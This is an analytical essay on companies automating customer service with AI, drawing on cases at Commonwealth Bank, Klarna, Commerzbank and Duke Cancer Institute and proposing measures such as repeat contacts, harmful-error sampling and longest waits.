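In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision the next month. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles weren't redundant. The bank apologised and let the workers stay, move to another role or take redundancy.

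Commonwealth Bank had said its chatbot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union had taken the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for refusing to be open about call volumes.

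Even the bank's own figure doesn't seem to justify the cuts. At 10 minutes each, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. The calls would have occupied 45 full-time staff only if each took about 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, and it hasn't published its calculation. The case is good evidence that companies can misjudge how much work a bot removes, but it doesn't show whether customers disliked the bot.

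Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish pay-later company Klarna, had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left, and that he hoped to reach 2,000. In May 2025 he changed course. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that he admitted AI-only support had reduced quality.

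This was less of a return to human service than many headlines implied. Klarna's AI assistant was still handling around two-thirds of inquiries, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna reverses AI-only customer service, rehires human agents*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was testing a scheme in which people log in and work from home, and hoped these workers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. The new hiring could therefore improve the human service without adding many people.

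Klarna's main change was to promise customers that they could always reach a human. *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) describes how, by July 2026, the company was moving towards using AI for repetitive requests and people for complex or sensitive ones. Klarna could probably have made this change without the drop in quality if it had kept the human option from the start.

### Deployments that seem to be working

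Commonwealth Bank also kept using AI, and a single system built with Microsoft now handles more than two million conversations a month. Tarre (2026) explains in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that a central AI identifies what each customer wants and routes the request. A chatbot answers simple questions, while a fraud dispute follows a fixed series of steps that the AI can't depart from. If a customer's language suggests vulnerability, the system passes the conversation and its history to a human specialist.

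In May 2026, about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations ended with a solution in the messaging channel. This is promising, but the figure comes from the bank and appears in a case study by Microsoft, which supplied the technology. It covers only self-service messaging, and the contact centre also receives about 50,000 phone calls a day. Neither company says how many of the customers counted as helped came back later with the same problem.

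Similarly, the assistant at Commerzbank, a large German bank, handles more than 30,000 conversations a month and resolves about 75% of them by itself, according to Microsoft's *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service*. Much of its work, such as balance queries and account changes, suits automation. But there are still about 7,500 conversations a month that it can't finish alone.

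The best example from health care is a more recent pilot at Duke Cancer Institute. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that an AI voice agent had cut by nearly two-thirds the share of calls going directly to triage nurses, who decide how urgently a patient needs care. The institute is now extending the system to all eight of its sites in North Carolina. The AI collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical, so nurses can spend more time on patients with severe side effects (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*).

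Another Duke department, the endocrinology division, had nurses screen hundreds of patient messages a week, many of them administrative. This spared doctors but moved much of the work to the nurses, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Software can remove some of that work instead of shifting it to other staff.

However, the pilot's headline figure, the fall in calls to nurses, measures only workload. Calls would fall whether the AI had filtered out questions about parking or patients with a dangerous fever. To show that the service is safe, the institute would need to check how many urgent patients the AI sent to the wrong place and how long they waited.

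### What automation saves, and whom it reaches

Human service is expensive. Suppose a human agent costs $30 an hour and a 10-minute case therefore costs $5. If people handled all 10,000 contacts, the bank would spend $50,000 a day. If AI resolved 60% of them, the bank would spend $20,000 a day on agents and save nearly $11 million a year, before the cost of the software. Staff turnover adds to the cost of human service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre staff leave each year and that each departure costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000.

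A bank that refused to automate would have to pass these costs on to customers or offer less service. Limited service is common. A clinic that answers its phone from nine to five on weekdays is available for 40 of the week's 168 hours, and an automated line could cover the other 128. By early 2024 Klarna's assistant had held about 2.3 million conversations in more than 35 languages, according to Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. Few companies could afford human agents for all those languages, especially at night.

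Customers value AI's availability and speed. In Deloitte's small survey, 61% named round-the-clock availability as a benefit of AI. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), a survey that included 1,000 British consumers, found that 59% were comfortable with AI where it improves response times, but only 14% were comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems.

Without an automated service, patients would therefore sometimes have no service at all, so a strict rule that a human must answer could leave some of them worse off. But a clinic that opens an automated line at night needs someone on call, because people will call it with emergencies. The clinic also has to test the service in each language it offers, because an AI that recognizes "tightness in my chest" in English may miss the usual Vietnamese expression for it.

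Automating customer service can't fix a shortage of what callers need, such as doctors' appointments. Patients in American cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a non-urgent check-up with a family doctor, according to a survey that Kayser cites. A voice agent can book the appointment at midnight, but the patient will still wait about three weeks unless the clinic uses some of the savings from automation to free up doctors' time.

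Giving priority to urgent and difficult problems is a fairer way to limit the cost of human agents than reserving them for customers who pay more. Charging more would cover the cost of the staff, but it would leave poorer customers with the AI, and lower-income Americans are the least comfortable with AI in their care.

### Measuring whether the service works

Many contact centres judge themselves by average call length, cost per contact and "call deflection", the number of calls that never reach a human agent. All of these figures improve when a customer gives up in frustration. The measures below are less likely to improve when the service has failed the customer.

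| Measure | How to count it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The customer confirms the solution, or doesn't return within a set period | Counting every closed chat as a success |
| Repeat contact | The same customer returns with the same problem by any route | Counting only returns to the chatbot |
| Harmful errors | Staff check random conversations as well as complaints | Relying on complaints alone |
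| Time to reach a person | From the customer's first request for a human | Starting the clock when the customer joins the queue |

Resolution rates should be measured together with repeat contacts. If a chatbot closes 6,000 of 10,000 cases, the bank may report a resolution rate of 60%. If 1,200 of those customers call the next day about the same problem, the true rate is 48%, and a bank that planned its staffing around 60% has too few staff. Satisfaction scores may not reveal this. At Taobao, ratings improved while repeat contacts stayed the same.

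Harmful errors are hard to measure because they should be rare. Suppose the AI gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A manager who reads 100 random conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. She would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such error. Yet an AI that handled 6,000 conversations a day would make about six such errors daily. A clinic should therefore also search for risky conversations, such as those in which a patient mentioned a symptom but never reached a nurse. Software can help find these conversations, but clinicians should judge them.

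An average waiting time can hide the longest waits. If 95 customers reach a person in one minute and five wait an hour, the average is just under four minutes. The five may include the widow who can't use the chatbot and the patient whose symptoms it misunderstood. A bank or clinic should report the longest waits separately, and compare all of these measures by age, language and disability.

A clinic, insurer or bank should also keep its phone staff until the figures have held up through a busy period, such as the end of the tax year or a flu season. If it dismisses experienced staff after a quiet month, they may not be available when the calls return.
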